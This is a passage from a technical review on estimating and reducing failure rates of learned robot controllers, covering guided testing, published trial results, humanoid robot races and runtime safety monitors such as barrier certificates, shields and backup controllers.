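Uesato and colleagues proved that the best q is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). Relative to how often each occurs in normal use, a start with a 1% chance of failure is then tested a tenth as often as one that always fails. Weighting by f(x) instead of √f(x) would make that a hundredth. Since f(x) is unknown, they used the predictor's estimate. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of attempts, their method needed 750 driving episodes, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000.

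They also used the estimates to choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid's controller. Under random testing, 36 versions never failed, so its results could not rank them. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, provide an upper bound that allows for failures the search has missed. They draw a fraction α of the tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal conditions, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is then no higher than

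Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)]

where Z is the estimate and V the variance of the weighted results. The last term covers failures that the tests may have missed. In the example with 1,000 tests, α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, it makes the bound about 1.7%, although the estimate is 0.02%. Even 1,000 clean random tests would give a tighter bound, 0.3%.

The advantage of guided tests appears in longer series. In a simulated braking task, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/n with guided tests and about 1/√n with random tests, where n is the number of tests.

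### Newer searches

Some failures require two rare conditions at once. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, point out that the probabilities of the two conditions multiply. If the balancing robot fails only when a large lean coincides with a badly timed shove, and each has a probability of one in 1,000, random tests need about a million episodes per failure. A search that only makes large leans more common will still find few failures because badly timed shoves remain rare.

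DiffTilt changes the probabilities of complete scenarios, including how the machine moves. A generative model proposes the scenarios, and the search favours those with a high danger score. Khandait and colleagues proved that this makes failures more frequent if the score tends to rank them above safe runs. Uesato's failure predictor must meet much the same condition.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of searching for failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The software selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and is not a learned controller, but finding its rare failures poses the same problem as finding a learned controller's. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position contained errors.

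The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors, but by the rule of three, its collision rate could still be as high as 0.15%. One search used reinforcement learning to find harmful errors. After 1,000 training runs, it caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs, but these collisions mostly followed one pattern and required very unlikely errors. A second search repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and required errors that were more likely to occur.

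These percentages are collision rates in the searches, not in normal use. The truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid four of the second search's nine collisions, and Warner and colleagues attribute only the other five to the planner. They did not test whether any of the collisions would happen on a real road.

Searches that change a disturbance at every step have another problem, which is that the weights of the steps multiply. If a search makes each of 100 disturbances 10% more likely than normal, the run's weight is 1/1.1^100, or about one in 14,000. If it makes each 10% less likely, the weight is about 38,000, and a single failure with that weight would dominate the estimate.

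*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights for training. A failure predictor selects dangerous scenarios for a specialist policy, and the weights partly restore the scenarios' normal frequencies. Unlike Uesato's, this predictor learns from the current policy and can be retrained after each update, so it doesn't depend on old failures resembling new ones. But it still needs enough failures to learn from, and these become rarer as the policy improves.

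### Combining simulated and physical trials

Badithela and colleagues run many simulated trials and correct their average with a small number of paired trials, each run once in reality and once in a matching simulation:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 85% in simulation. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by 15 percentage points, and subtracting this from 90% gives an estimate of 75%. This correction removes the simulator's bias on average, provided the paired trials are a random sample of the same situations.

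The benefit of adding simulated trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real outcomes. In one test, a physical arm had to pick up various toy kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated evaluations to 60 paired real and simulated ones narrowed the confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.160. By the researchers' measure of hardware savings, matching this with physical trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. In another test, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation did not help.

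More simulation can't remove the uncertainty in the correction, which limits the method's use for rare failures. Even if simulation and reality agree in all 60 paired trials, by the rule of three they could still disagree in almost 5% of cases. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated and real trials in bounds that stay valid whenever testing stops, so engineers can add physical trials until the answer is precise enough.

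### Situations outside the tests

All these estimates cover only the situations in the test distribution. If a situation has zero probability under that distribution, importance sampling gives any failure there zero weight. The humanoid in the study by Uesato and colleagues always started in a standing pose taken from a run in which a trained controller had stayed upright. Its rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes therefore does not measure the failure rate of a robot that starts on ice or hanging from a crane.

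If a fraction m of real episodes falls outside the test distribution, the overall failure rate is

(1 − m) × (rate inside) + m × (rate outside)

Suppose the controller fails once in 110,000 episodes of the kinds the tests cover, but one episode in 1,000 is of a kind the tests leave out, and the controller fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate is then about one in 2,000, some 56 times the measured rate. More tests from the same distribution would not reveal the difference.

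Engineers can estimate m by comparing the test distribution with records of actual use, but the rule of three applies too. If 3,000 independently chosen episodes are all of kinds that the tests included, m could still be as high as 0.1%. Without evidence about how the controller behaves in the missing situations, engineers can't rule out that those situations alone cause a failure in one of every 1,000 episodes.

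## How often do learned controllers fail on physical systems?

Each published failure rate describes one controller under one set of test conditions, and the rates are too different to combine into an overall rate for learned controllers. In physical tests from 2025 and 2026, controllers failed in 4% to 89% of trials, depending on the robot, the task, the training and the definition of failure. Many researchers don't state how many trials they ran.

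### What researchers report

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded published methods by where their developers had validated them.

| Level | Where the developers validated the method |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only in simulation |
| 1 | In a laboratory, under limited conditions |
| 2 | In a laboratory, under diverse conditions |
| 3 | In real operation, within a confined setting |
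| 4 | In real operation, under diverse and representative conditions |
| 5 | In commercial products |

The grades are based entirely on the experiments that developers chose to describe, and many papers described a single real-world trial. By the formula behind the rule of three, one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

A high level doesn't imply a low failure rate either, because a controller in a commercial product is at level 5 whether it fails once a day or once a year. In 2024, four-legged walking was one of the most mature areas. Companies such as ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had reported using reinforcement learning in their walking robots, for work including industrial inspection, delivery and rescue. Controllers for jumping and for getting up after a fall were less mature, since researchers had validated them only on flat surfaces.

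A more recent survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), covers 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered robot hands. It found a stated success criterion for 98 methods, but the number of trials behind a reported rate for only 70. Abuelsamen treats these counts as minimums because the survey may have missed some figures.

When researchers report how many trials they ran, the number is usually small. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) examined 13 recent papers on policies that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The most common number of trials was 10 to 20 per condition, and none of the papers included confidence intervals. *PhAIL* names one recent exception, which used 50 to 200 trials per condition and operators who did not know which policy they were running.

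Some papers acknowledge that such tests establish little. *NoTVLA* (2025), which presents a method for adapting general-purpose robot policies, reports 20 trials per task on a physical robot, but describes the results as "deployment sanity checks" and relies mainly on other evidence. Each result also comes from only one trained network, so the figures don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

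Even 20 trials can contain less information than the number suggests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, points out that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. If the camera has slipped slightly that morning, it affects every trial in the session. With a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of any two trials in a session, 20 trials are worth about

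20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 7

independent ones.

Shi and colleagues tested each of their robot-arm policies in two sessions. One trained network successfully picked up and placed an object in 15 of 32 trials in one session and 22 of 32 in the other. The difference could be chance, but if something in the setup had changed between sessions, more trials within a single session would not have revealed it.

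### What counts as a failure

Failure rates are comparable only if they measure the same event, and Abuelsamen found no two identical criteria among the 98. One grasping test requires a hand to hold the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another, in simulation, requires only half a second. A five-second grip would fail the first test but meet the time limit of the second.

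Researchers agree more closely on how to test whether a hand can turn an object to a chosen orientation. In its early work, OpenAI counted a goal as reached when the error was below 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). Later researchers kept this tolerance or tightened it, in one case to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), so a 15-degree error can count as a success in one study but not in another.

The measured failure rate also depends on when success is checked. Visual Dexterity, which turns objects to a target orientation in a robot hand, measured the error when the controller predicted that it had reached the goal and stopped. If the object passes through the right orientation and then turns too far, this test counts a failure, while a test that checks at every step could count a success. The paper also notes that the task is much easier with the hand below the object, because a hand that faces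 down has to hold the object up while turning it.

Time limits have a similar effect. In PhAIL, a robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the test records how long each item takes. Arkhangelskiy counts a hard failure when an item ends up outside the work area, when a dropped item is still lying where it fell at the end of the run, or when the robot triggers a safety stop. If time runs out while the robot is still trying, the attempt counts as slow but not as a hard failure.

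Suppose an arm places 60% of items within 30 seconds and 85% within four minutes, loses 5%, and is still working on the other 10% when the test ends. Its failure rate is 40% with a limit of 30 seconds and 15% with a limit of four minutes. If only lost items count as failures, the rate is 5%.

The choice of measure can also change which controller looks best. ACT ranked third of the four models in PhAIL by average time per item, with hard failures counted as the maximum time, but first by the probability of finishing an item faster than a person controlling the same arm remotely. ACT's times were spread differently from those of the other models, so no single number could summarise the comparison.

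### Measured failure rates

The table gives results from physical robots for which the researchers stated the number of trials. The 95% intervals assume that the trials were independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

| Robot and task | Year | Trials | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 humanoid, five balancing poses (HuB) | 2025 | 25 | 1 | 4% (1–20%) |
| G1 humanoid, same poses, earlier method (HuB) | 2025 | 25 | 21 | 84% (65–94%) |
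| Robot hand, assembly (Play2Perfect) | 2026 | 60 | 18 | 30% (20–43%) |
| Robot arm, familiar conditions (Chen and colleagues) | 2026 | 90 | 14 | 16% (9–24%) |
| Robot arm, new lighting, backgrounds and positions (Chen and colleagues) | 2026 | 90 | 25 | 28% (20–38%) |
| Robot arm, four tasks, familiar conditions (Yu and colleagues) | 2026 | 80 | 5 | 6% (3–14%) |
| Robot arm, four tasks, conditions in which an earlier policy had failed (Yu and colleagues) | 2026 | 80 | 8 | 10% (5–19%) |
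| Robot arm, four tasks, π0.5 trained partly in simulation (Shi and colleagues) | 2026 | 164 | 68 | 41% (34–49%) |
| Robot arm, four tasks, OpenVLA trained only on demonstrations (Shi and colleagues) | 2026 | 164 | 146 | 89% (83–93%) |

These rates are per attempt, so converting them to failures per hour requires knowing how often the robot makes an attempt. At one attempt a minute, a 6% failure rate means about four failures an hour, which would be far too many for an unsupervised factory robot. At one attempt a day, it means about two failures a month.

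Most of these were task failures, not safety failures, so the table can't show how often these controllers would injure someone or break something.

Averaging over tasks hides large differences between them. Shi and colleagues trained two general-purpose policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, with their co-training method and tested both on the same four tasks. The number of failures in each task can be calculated from the success rates they report.

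| Task | Trials per policy | OpenVLA failures | π0.5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 64 | 27 | 12 |
| Push the cube named in an instruction | 60 | 19 | 49 |
| Open a drawer | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Close a drawer | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| All trials together | 164 | 60 (37%) | 68 (41%) |
| Average of the four failure rates | – | 36% | 34% |

π0.5 never failed to close the drawer, but it failed to push the right cube in 82% of trials. The two summary rows even disagree about which policy is better. OpenVLA failed less often over all trials, while π0.5 has the lower average across tasks, because that average gives the 20 drawer-closing trials the same weight as the 60 cube-pushing ones. Neither weighting need match how often people would ask for each task.

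The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of network. When Shi and colleagues trained π0.5 only on human demonstrations, it failed all 60 cube-pushing trials and all 20 drawer-opening trials. When they trained the same network with simulated practice, it opened the drawer in 13 of 20 trials. A failure rate for π0.5 on a robot arm therefore means little without the training method.

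Long runs without failure also help estimate failure rates. Javed and colleagues' joystick robot ran for 145 hours without human intervention, so by the rule of three it would need help at most about once every 48 hours. This estimate doesn't count lost games, and it applies to a robot that the team had already repaired and fitted with a protective reflex.

### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Research teams choose their own tests and decide when to publish, so races give a more public count of failures. Since 2025, Beijing has held a half-marathon for humanoid robots over 21.1 kilometres of road.

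Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) gives the organisers' figures for the first humanoid robot half marathon as 20 teams and a winning time of about 2 hours 40 minutes. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* gives 21 contestants, of which six finished. With either count of entrants, about 70% did not finish. Some robots collapsed on the starting line, and others crashed into a railing within metres, according to a Reuters timeline in The Standard's *From science fair to strategic showcase*.

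A year later, the winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes. The Standard, citing Chinese state media, reports that 47 of the more than 100 teams that entered completed the race, a failure rate above 53%. But Newsgd's *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum* puts the number of participating teams at just over 70, which would make the failure rate about a third.

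Some teams may have registered and not started, although Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) also reports that over 100 teams competed on the day. If 100 teams started, the completion rate rose from 30% to 47%, which could be chance given how few robots ran in 2025. If only 70 started, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The completion rates can be converted into distances if we assume that a race ends at the first serious failure and that such a failure is equally likely on every kilometre. If a share F of the robots finishes, the average distance between race-ending failures is

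21.1 / −ln(F) kilometres

The estimated distance per failure is about 18 kilometres for six finishers out of 20, 28 kilometres for 47 out of 100, and 53 kilometres for 47 out of 70. By this estimate, the robots became more reliable per kilometre.

Failures may not have become less frequent per hour between the 2025 and 2026 races. At the 2025 winner's speed of about 8 kilometres an hour, 18 kilometres take 2.2 hours. At the 2026 winner's speed of 25 kilometres an hour, 28 kilometres take 1.1 hours and 53 kilometres take 2.1. Most robots were slower than the winners, so these times are not estimates for the whole field. Still, a comparison between the two races can depend on whether one counts failures by distance or by time.

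### What the race results mix together

Neither completion rate measures how often learned controllers failed. In 2025, nearly all the robots needed constant remote control. China Daily describes engineers jogging beside them, correcting their direction and sometimes physically preventing a fall. A person probably can't direct every joint of a running humanoid, so the robot's own controller presumably still did much of the balancing. If such a robot ran into a railing, the cause could have been the operator's steering, a bad response by the controller, or a failed joint.

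For 2026, the organisers encouraged teams to do without operators and multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. About 38% of the registered teams entered robots that navigated on their own, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). These robots could still receive human help in four kinds of situation, according to Li Wenyao's race report for Huanqiu.

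Ara (2026) reports that a remote-controlled robot had the fastest net time, 48 minutes and 19 seconds, despite falling 100 metres before the finish. The multiplier raised its time to just under 58 minutes, so the autonomous robot won. Semafor's *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) describes the winner as a remote-controlled robot that crashed and needed human help, but China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) describes it as autonomous. Semafor may have confused the two robots.

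The robot that fell, whichever it was, still counted as a finisher, so counting only the teams that did not finish misses some falls. "Autonomous" means only that no operator steered the robot. A team could meet that condition with a hand-written program for navigation, balance or both, instead of a learned controller.

Newsgd reports that Honor, the phone company that built the winner, took the first six places with robots of the same model, so the finishers weren't independent tests of different designs either. The completion rate depends on how many robots of each model entered, as well as on how reliable each model is. Publishing results by model, with the number of starters and the reason for each withdrawal, would remove much of this uncertainty.

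A later competition with less human involvement shows how hard it is to separate hardware failures from control failures. In most track races at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, an operator could give one command at the start, and the robot then had to run alone. *From "Shy Sprint" to 1,500-Metre Endurance Race* (Liu Jia, 2026) reports that several teams failed to finish the 1,500-metre final. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the centre that built the winning robot, explained that a robot may lean steeply into a bend on the first lap without falling, but by the third or fourth lap its joints have heated up and it may no longer be stable in the same position.

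If a robot falls because its joints overheated, an engineer can call the cause a hardware fault. It is also a change in dynamics, because the same command now has a different effect, and a gap in training if the controller never practised with hot joints. Either better cooling or better training might have prevented the fall.

### Help that nobody counts

People also help robots recover in laboratories by picking up dropped objects, putting the arm back in its starting pose and restarting programs. Arkhangelskiy warns that PhAIL's main score leaves out time for resets, recovery and human intervention, so it doesn't translate directly into warehouse output. Suppose an arm makes 60 attempts an hour, fails in 10% of them, and needs a person for two minutes after each failure. It would take up 12 minutes of someone's time every hour, even though its success rate is 90%.

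Repeating failed trials can lower the reported failure rate. Suppose a robot fails in 6 of 20 trials, and the researchers blame three of the failures on a badly prepared scene and repeat those trials. If all three repeats succeed, the reported failure rate drops from 30% to 15%. The researchers may be right about the scene, but readers can judge this only if they know about the repeats.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes resets, repeated runs, hours of robot time and the number of trials used to adjust the system before the test. It applies the checklist to published work on a robot arm for which developers had recorded 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. The papers gave success rates but no figures for adjustment trials, resets or robot time, so the amount of work needed to reach those rates remained unknown.

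### How selection changes the figures

Developers usually train several versions of a controller before they publish. If they test each one and report only the best result, the reported success rate is too high, even when every trial is genuine. Suppose five versions all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets 20 trials. The best of the five will on average succeed in about 82% of its trials by chance. The reported failure rate is then about 18%, while the true rate is 30%. Running new trials on the chosen version and reporting only those would remove this bias.

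Published results are also selective, because papers rarely describe robots that fall over at every attempt. An investor who watched the games in August told Liu Jia that robots specially prepared for the event usually performed better. The results reflect how much effort a team put into those races, as well as how good its robot is in general.

The choice of test conditions can also make learned controllers look worse. Researchers comparing two training methods need a task hard enough to show a difference, so they avoid tasks that every policy completes. Yu and colleagues deliberately tested under conditions in which an earlier policy had failed. A company deploying a robot would instead choose tasks and surroundings in which it rarely fails. Published failure rates could therefore be above or below those in everyday use, and no simple correction would remove the difference.

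The evidence also covers few kinds of hardware. Four robot hands account for almost all the experiments in Abuelsamen's survey, so even perfectly reported failure rates for this field would mostly describe those four. One model, the Allegro, appears in 35 of the 113 papers. Eight other hands that people can buy or build from published plans appear in none.

### The missing comparison with conventional control

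To tell whether learning is responsible for a controller's failures, engineers need to compare its failure rate with a conventional controller's on the same hardware. If a robot hand drops parts in 30% of trials under a learned controller, it might drop them in 10% or in 60% under a conventional one. Chen, Yu and Shi and their colleagues compared ways of training, which helps engineers improve a learned controller but not decide whether to use one. Agyei and colleagues flew classical and learned controllers on the same drone, but all of them completed the sequence, so the flights didn't distinguish their failure rates.

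Some tasks have no obvious conventional controller to compare with a learned one. The classical theory of grasping can determine whether a given set of contacts will hold an object still, but Abuelsamen explains that it can't determine what the fingers should do next, and that its equations change form whenever a finger makes or breaks contact. Learning took over partly because it at least produces a controller that runs on a robot.

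Other machines combine learned and conventional control. Tang and colleagues describe four-legged robots in which a learned policy chooses the positions of the legs or the rhythm of the steps, and a conventional controller based on a physical model carries out the movement. We can't tell from a count of falls whether the policy chose a bad foothold or the conventional controller missed a good one.

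PhAIL compares its four models with people. In 396 of its roughly 990 recorded runs, a person remotely controls the same arm with the same objects. The best model took about seven times as long per item as the people did. Because the arm and gripper were the same, weak motors or a clumsy gripper can't explain most of that gap. The same comparison could help explain failures. If both the policy and the person keep dropping the scissors, the gripper is a likely cause, but if only the policy drops them, the control is the more likely cause.

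Comparing a learned controller with a person is imperfect, because the person may see the scene better than the robot's cameras do and has a lifetime of experience handling objects. To compare policies fairly with each other, Arkhangelskiy recommends switching between them in random order within a session and hiding from the operator which one is running. The random order keeps a worn gripper or a change in the light from affecting only one policy. Testers could include a conventional controller in the same rotation where one exists.

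### Can the failures be divided by cause?

The literature doesn't show how many failures come from biased data, insufficient training, sensing or actuation, because researchers seldom record causes in a way that allows such a count. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* finds that the published work it examines doesn't report causes of failure systematically, so its checklist asks for a primary and a secondary cause for each failure.

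Researchers who look for causes of failure may identify only the obvious ones, such as the lost objects in the Play2Perfect tests. A count of only these causes would miss small sensing errors and probably attribute some of their effects to the policy.

Even with better records, the shares of failures attributed to each cause would not add up to 100%, because one failure can have several necessary causes. For example, the balancing robot fell when it had a heavy load and a weak battery, and fixing either problem would have prevented the fall.

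Suppose engineers could replay 100 failures of a robot with one thing changed each time, and perfect sensors prevented 50 of the failures while better training prevented 80. At least 30 failures would then belong to both groups, and assigning each of them to just one cause would be arbitrary. The useful figures are the 50 and the 80, which measure how much each repair would help that robot in those conditions. Obtaining them requires repeated trials with the suspected cause removed, which is much more work than labelling a video of a failure.

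## Can a faulty action be caught in time and traced to its cause?

Engineers can repeat a failure with one suspected cause removed, but this helps only after the damage is done. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the controller while it runs and can raise an alarm, stop the machine or replace an action. Some monitors detect situations that differ from training, some predict a breach of the safety requirement, and some change the action before it reaches the motors. One system can combine all three.

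### What a monitor can notice

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to compare each reading with the range in the training data. If the balancing robot trained on leans of up to 5 degrees, the monitor raises an alarm at a reading of 6, even if the policy handles 6 degrees well. It raises no alarm if a faulty sensor reads 2 degrees while the robot leans 6.

Camera images can't be checked against a simple range, but engineers can train several networks on the same data and measure how much their outputs disagree. The networks tend to agree on inputs like those in training, so disagreement suggests that an input is unfamiliar. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, cite a method for autonomous driving that uses such a group of networks to detect unfamiliar conditions.

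A monitor can also watch the policy's behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes two such monitors that need no examples of failure. Policies that act in chunks often plan more actions than they execute before planning again, so successive plans overlap. One monitor raises an alarm when the overlapping parts differ too much, a sign of erratic behaviour. A robot that consistently does the wrong thing would pass this check, so the other monitor uses an AI model that interprets images to assess whether the task is progressing.

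### How much time there is

An alarm is useful only while a safe action is still available. The timing condition is

detection time + decision time + time for the brakes to engage ≤ time until failure becomes unavoidable

For example, the simulated rover that Phan and colleagues trained needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. It must also stay 0.2 metres from obstacles, plus another centimetre in case something sticks out between two sensor beams. It must therefore start braking fully at least 0.41 metres from an obstacle. Its sensors reach 2 metres, so a rover heading straight for an obstacle at top speed has (2 − 0.41)/0.8 ≈ 2 seconds from the first reading to start braking. Without braking, it would hit the obstacle after 2.5 seconds, so an alarm in the last half second comes too late to keep the required distance.

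Higher speed leaves less time to catch a faulty action. At 1.6 metres per second, the same rover would need a longer distance to stop, 0.8 metres, and would cover the remaining distance twice as fast, which leaves about 0.6 seconds.

### Monitoring a safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an alarm helps when the machine changes after training. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If B starts at 0.05, its expected value stays at or below 0.05, so the machine has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

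When a network learns B from data, the condition that B does not rise on average may be false in some states, or become false when the machine changes. The monitor tests this condition during the run with bets like those that N-SCORE uses to compare two policies. Its evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

1 + λ × (new B − old B)

The stake λ is zero when B has mostly been falling recently and grows when B keeps rising. If the certificate is valid, the evidence has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10 during a run, so raising an alarm at 10 causes false alarms in at most 10% of runs.

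Suppose B rises by 25% a step and the monitor always bets the maximum. The evidence also grows by 25% a step and reaches 10 at the 11th step. Cao and colleagues wanted earlier alarms for a robot arm, so they used a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and climbs to 10 by the end of the run. With this threshold, the same evidence would trigger an alarm at the sixth step, but the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 10% to about 27%.

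They tested the monitor on a simulated arm controlled by π0.5. The three tasks were to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. The certificate for each task came from 20 runs without faults. They then injected six faults and ran each task ten times per fault. Four of the faults turned the arm's horizontal commands by a fixed angle, and in one of these the motors also ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot's commands went to zero and its brakes locked the joints.

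| Fault (30 runs each) | Unsafe, no stop | Unsafe, stop at alarm | Completed, no stop | Completed, stop at alarm | Completed after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands turned by 90° | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Commands turned by 137° | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Commands turned by 180° | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Turned by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
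| Push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| All 180 runs | 46.11% | 10.56% | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

Stopping at the alarm prevented most of the unsafe runs. With the stop, only 5.56% of the faulty runs completed the task, compared with 6.67% without it, so the faults caused most of the failures. The stop kept two runs from completing the task, both under the weaker push, which never drove the arm out of its workspace even without the stop. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm.

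Cao and colleagues used three extra runs to estimate how the robot's hand now moved in response to commands. They then adjusted the policy's commands so that the hand moved as it had before the fault. If a fault turns every command by 90 degrees, for example, the adjustment turns it back. Completions rose to 56.11% of runs, and only one run in 180 (0.56%) was unsafe. They left the certificate unchanged in this test. On a simpler simulated system, they retrained the certificate and the policy together, and unsafe runs fell from 42.88% to 0.04%.

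The stop helps only if the alarm comes early enough, and 19 runs stayed unsafe despite it. In the worst cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. When an alarm came before the exit, it typically came 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, earlier. With a constant threshold of 10, the share of runs that were unsafe despite the stop doubled to 22.22%.

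An early alarm also leaves less data to learn from. For two of the faults on the bowl task, the early alarms left fewer than 100 recorded steps per fault, and only one of 20 runs succeeded after the update. The constant threshold left 141 and 115 steps, and 16 of 20 runs succeeded.

The alarm detects that the certificate no longer fits the machine, which does not always lead to a breach. It went off in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, although only 83 would have left the workspace. The certificate also used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, which a physical robot would have to estimate from noisy sensors.

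### Changing a single action

*MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) repairs the action instead of stopping the robot. A network predicts a score for the whole run from the current state and the proposed action. The score is positive if the run will meet its requirement. If the predicted score is too low, the program shifts the action in up to three small steps in the direction that raises the score.

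To train this network, the researchers recorded 5,000 runs for each task and controller, adding noise to the actions so that enough runs failed. They labeled every action with the final score of its run. This label is crude because a harmless action early in a failed run gets the same bad score as the mistake that caused the failure.

The tests used five simulated robot-arm tasks and required the controller to complete each task, so the results provide little evidence about physical harm. The network classified 83% to 94% of actions correctly. Repair raised the success rate from 82% to 86% for one controller that put a peg in a hole, and from 21% to 29% for one that had to keep a ball close to the centre of a tray. Most other gains were smaller. A second ball-balancing controller succeeded every time without repair, and the paper gives its success rate with repair as 93% in one place and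 100% in another. Repair added an average of 1.3 milliseconds per step, well within the 16.7 milliseconds available to a controller that runs 60 times a second.

A bad repair can do more harm than the original action. Wang and colleagues also tested an older method that predicts the effects of actions with a linear model. It lowered the success rate at catching a ball from 100% to 70% with one controller and from 97% to 60% with another.

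False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are unsafe, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of both safe and unsafe actions. It catches 9 unsafe actions but also flags 99 safe ones, so 11 of every 12 repairs change a safe action.

A shield blocks any action that would break a safety rule and substitutes an allowed one. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the shield a risk budget for the whole run. The limit for each step is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the first 50 steps use only 2, the limit rises to 8/50 = 0.16. The shield lowers the limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

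In four simulated driving tasks, this shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Tomashevskiy proves that every executed action stays within the limit if an allowed action always exists. A fast car with vehicles close on all sides may have no allowed action. The proof also takes the risk estimate as given, so an underestimate can let a dangerous action through.

### Switching to a backup controller

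Phan and colleagues based their backup on an older design called Simplex. A fast but unproven controller runs the machine, and a decision module checks each action it proposes. If the action would lead to a state from which a simple backup controller could no longer guarantee safety, the backup takes over before the machine executes the action. Engineers need to prove only that the backup and the decision module are safe, and both are much simpler than the network.

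The backup controller stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe direction and drives on. In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until somebody switched the main controller back on. Phan and colleagues return control to the main controller automatically once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This threshold is the minimum braking distance of 0.41 metres plus the distance the rover covers at top speed in five steps of 0.1 seconds. The extra distance prevents constant switching between the two controllers.

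Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup can only switch off the pump, because no command can remove insulin from the body. The decision module therefore simulates the patient with the pump off and intervenes if blood sugar would drop below 4 millimoles per litre. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and the backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs. During these runs, the network kept retraining on its own unsafe proposals, as the rover's did. The backup never had to intervene in the next 9,600 runs.

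The guarantee assumes that the decision module has accurate information about the machine's state. If the rover's distance sensors read 0.3 metres too far, the backup starts braking less than 0.2 metres from the obstacle and hits it. Sensor errors that affect the controller also affect any monitor that uses the same sensors.

### When the policy repeats its mistake

Returning control to an unchanged policy can also cause problems. Fatima and colleagues added a rescue program to a learned driving policy in a simulator. The program took over when the car collided with something, left the road, or had barely moved for more than 50 steps. It then tried preset manoeuvres in a fixed order, such as reversing with the wheels turned. The table gives the average distance driven over 20 episodes.

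| Scene | No rescue program | Rescue program, original policy | Rescue program, policy trained with rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 36.1 m | 22.3 m | 38.8 m |
| Roundabout | 30.5 m | 33.0 m | 47.7 m |
| T-junction | 16.2 m | 9.5 m | 23.7 m |

With the original policy, the rescue program shortened the distance on the straight road and at the T-junction. Fatima and colleagues explain that after each rescue, the policy repeated the actions that had got the car stuck, which triggered another rescue. A fixed policy would be expected to do this, because it responds to similar observations in similar ways. The rescue counts at the T-junction also fit this explanation, with 12.7 per episode for the original policy and 8.7 for the policy trained with rescues.

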